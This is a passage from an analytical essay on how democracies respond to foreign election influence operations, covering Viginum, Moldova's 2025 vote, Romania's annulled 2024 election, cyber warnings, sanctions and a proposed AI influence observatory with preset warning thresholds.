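Viginum's evidence comes from public posts and websites, so the agency can show much of it without exposing an informant, and outsiders can check it. However, public data rarely shows who paid for a campaign or ordered it. Viginum also answers to the government in office, so its independence depends partly on an outside ethics and scientific committee. Its remit covers foreign operations, which keeps it out of ordinary arguments between French parties, although a foreign campaign may repeat a claim that French voters sincerely believe.

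Moldova went much further before its parliamentary election on 28 September 2025. President Maia Sandu publicly accused Russia of spending hundreds of millions of euros to influence the vote. Six days before the election, police carried out about 250 searches and detained 74 people over an alleged Russian-backed plan for riots. Two days before the election, the election commission excluded two pro-Russian parties over alleged illegal financing.

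Sandu's party kept its majority, but nobody can tell how much the response contributed. International observers criticised the late exclusion of parties because it left them little time to appeal. Sandu also had a stake in the result when she issued her warnings. AI-assisted propaganda was only part of the problem, and warnings about deepfakes would not stop the alleged vote-buying.

### Romania's annulled election

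Romania is the extreme case. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had polled in single digits for most of the campaign, won the first round of the presidential election on 24 November 2024 with about 23 percent of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. The Constitutional Court confirmed the first-round result on 2 December, then annulled the whole election on 6 December, when the runoff was two days away and voting had already begun abroad.

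In between, the president declassified intelligence documents. They described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the last two weeks of the election campaign, and one user who paid about $381,000 to other users promoting Georgescu. The documents also compared the methods with Russian ones, but contained neither proof that Russia directed the online campaign nor an estimate of how many votes it changed.

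The court's ruling cited undeclared funding and the non-transparent use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence". The published documents contained much more about coordinated accounts and paid influencers than about AI, so they give little reason to think AI decided the election.

The Romanian news outlet Snoop later reported that tax investigators had traced funding for one pro-Georgescu influencer campaign to the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate. In September 2025 prosecutors described a broad Russian influence campaign and charged Georgescu over an alleged post-annulment plot against the constitutional order. He denies wrongdoing, and the charges don't establish that manipulation won him the first round.

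Supporters of the annulment argue that hidden spending had made the contest unfair, and that this would have been even harder to correct after the runoff. Critics argue that the court cancelled more than nine million people's votes on evidence the public couldn't properly test. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, said in January 2025 that courts should annul elections only in exceptional circumstances, and that classified intelligence alone isn't enough to justify doing so.

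Based on what was public in December 2024, the critics have the stronger case. Illegal financing can justify heavy penalties, but cancelling a national vote requires good evidence that the violations could have changed the result. The annulment also gave Georgescu's supporters a real grievance. The authorities barred him from the May 2025 rerun, which the centrist Nicușor Dan won. If officials had exposed the undeclared promotion before the first round, voters could have judged it.

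### Warnings, sanctions and charges over hacking

Warnings about cyber operations are less controversial, since telling a hospital that criminals have its passwords doesn't restrict anyone's speech. In 2023, CISA sent more than 1,200 warnings to organisations after ransomware gangs had broken into their networks but before the gangs had locked their files. Britain's NCSC runs a free service that alerts organisations to signs of an attack on their networks.

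Both agencies still recommend familiar protections, such as quick patching, a second login check and offline backups, which makes sense because the NCSC found that AI agents were mostly exploiting familiar weaknesses. But defenders now have less time. A 2021 CISA directive normally gave federal agencies two weeks to fix newer flaws that attackers were already exploiting, but researchers using AI produced working exploits for the PaperCut flaws within a day. Organizations told to patch quickly therefore also need automatic updates, or people who can disconnect a vulnerable system until it is safe.

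Governments can also take legal action against the operators. In 2018 the US Justice Department charged 12 Russian military intelligence officers over the hacking of the Democratic campaign. The officers remain in Russia, where the US cannot arrest them, but the indictment gave the public an unusually detailed account of the operation. Charges can also restrict suspects' travel, and governments can seize servers and web addresses with court approval.

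Sanctions block a person's assets and stop companies from doing business with them. In December 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank. The Treasury said Russian military intelligence had helped pay for a network of at least 100 websites and for the centre's own server for generative AI tools, which let it avoid foreign hosting companies that might block it. The Treasury also accused the centre of manipulating a video to smear a 2024 vice-presidential candidate.

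Less than two years later, Storm-1516 used nearly the same method against Talarico. Sanctions may have slowed the work or made it more expensive, but they didn't end it. They are likely to work better against suppliers who need Western banks and customers, such as web hosts or advertising firms, than against staff in Moscow.

### An observatory and preset thresholds

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, who warned of autonomous AI swarms, proposed a United Nations-backed "AI Influence Observatory". Such a permanent body could combine evidence from AI companies, platforms and researchers, and publish it whichever party was in power. It would also keep working between elections, when operators build their networks.

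UN backing could weaken an observatory, because some UN member governments run influence operations and would want a say in its work. A network of universities and research groups in several democracies would be harder for any one government to block, but it would still need money and protection from lawsuits. The Stanford Internet Observatory, a leading American research group, shrank drastically in 2024 after lawsuits and pressure from Congress. An observatory would add little without access to company data, since private researchers can already trace operations such as Storm-1516's from public posts.

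Preset thresholds for issuing warnings would address the suspicion that officials speak or stay silent to help one side. An agency could promise to warn a target as soon as it has credible evidence. It could also promise to tell the public within 24 hours once officials have at least moderate confidence that a foreign operation is behind a claim and the claim has spread beyond the operation's own accounts. If the agency then said nothing, a legislature could ask which condition had not been met.

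View counts would be a poor trigger for official warnings, because an operator could buy fake views to provoke a warning and the news coverage that follows. The Matryoshka network's view counts were apparently inflated. Reposts by established, unconnected accounts are harder to fake. Agencies also need some discretion over warnings, because they may have to protect a source whose life is in danger.

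An agency could limit its warning to saying that a foreign operation is promoting a video, without ruling on every claim in it. This would partly answer the censorship objection. The Talarico video would probably have met such a threshold by the evening of 21 October, by which time large accounts had spread it and outside researchers had traced it. A warning the next day would have reached Texans with more than a week of early voting left.
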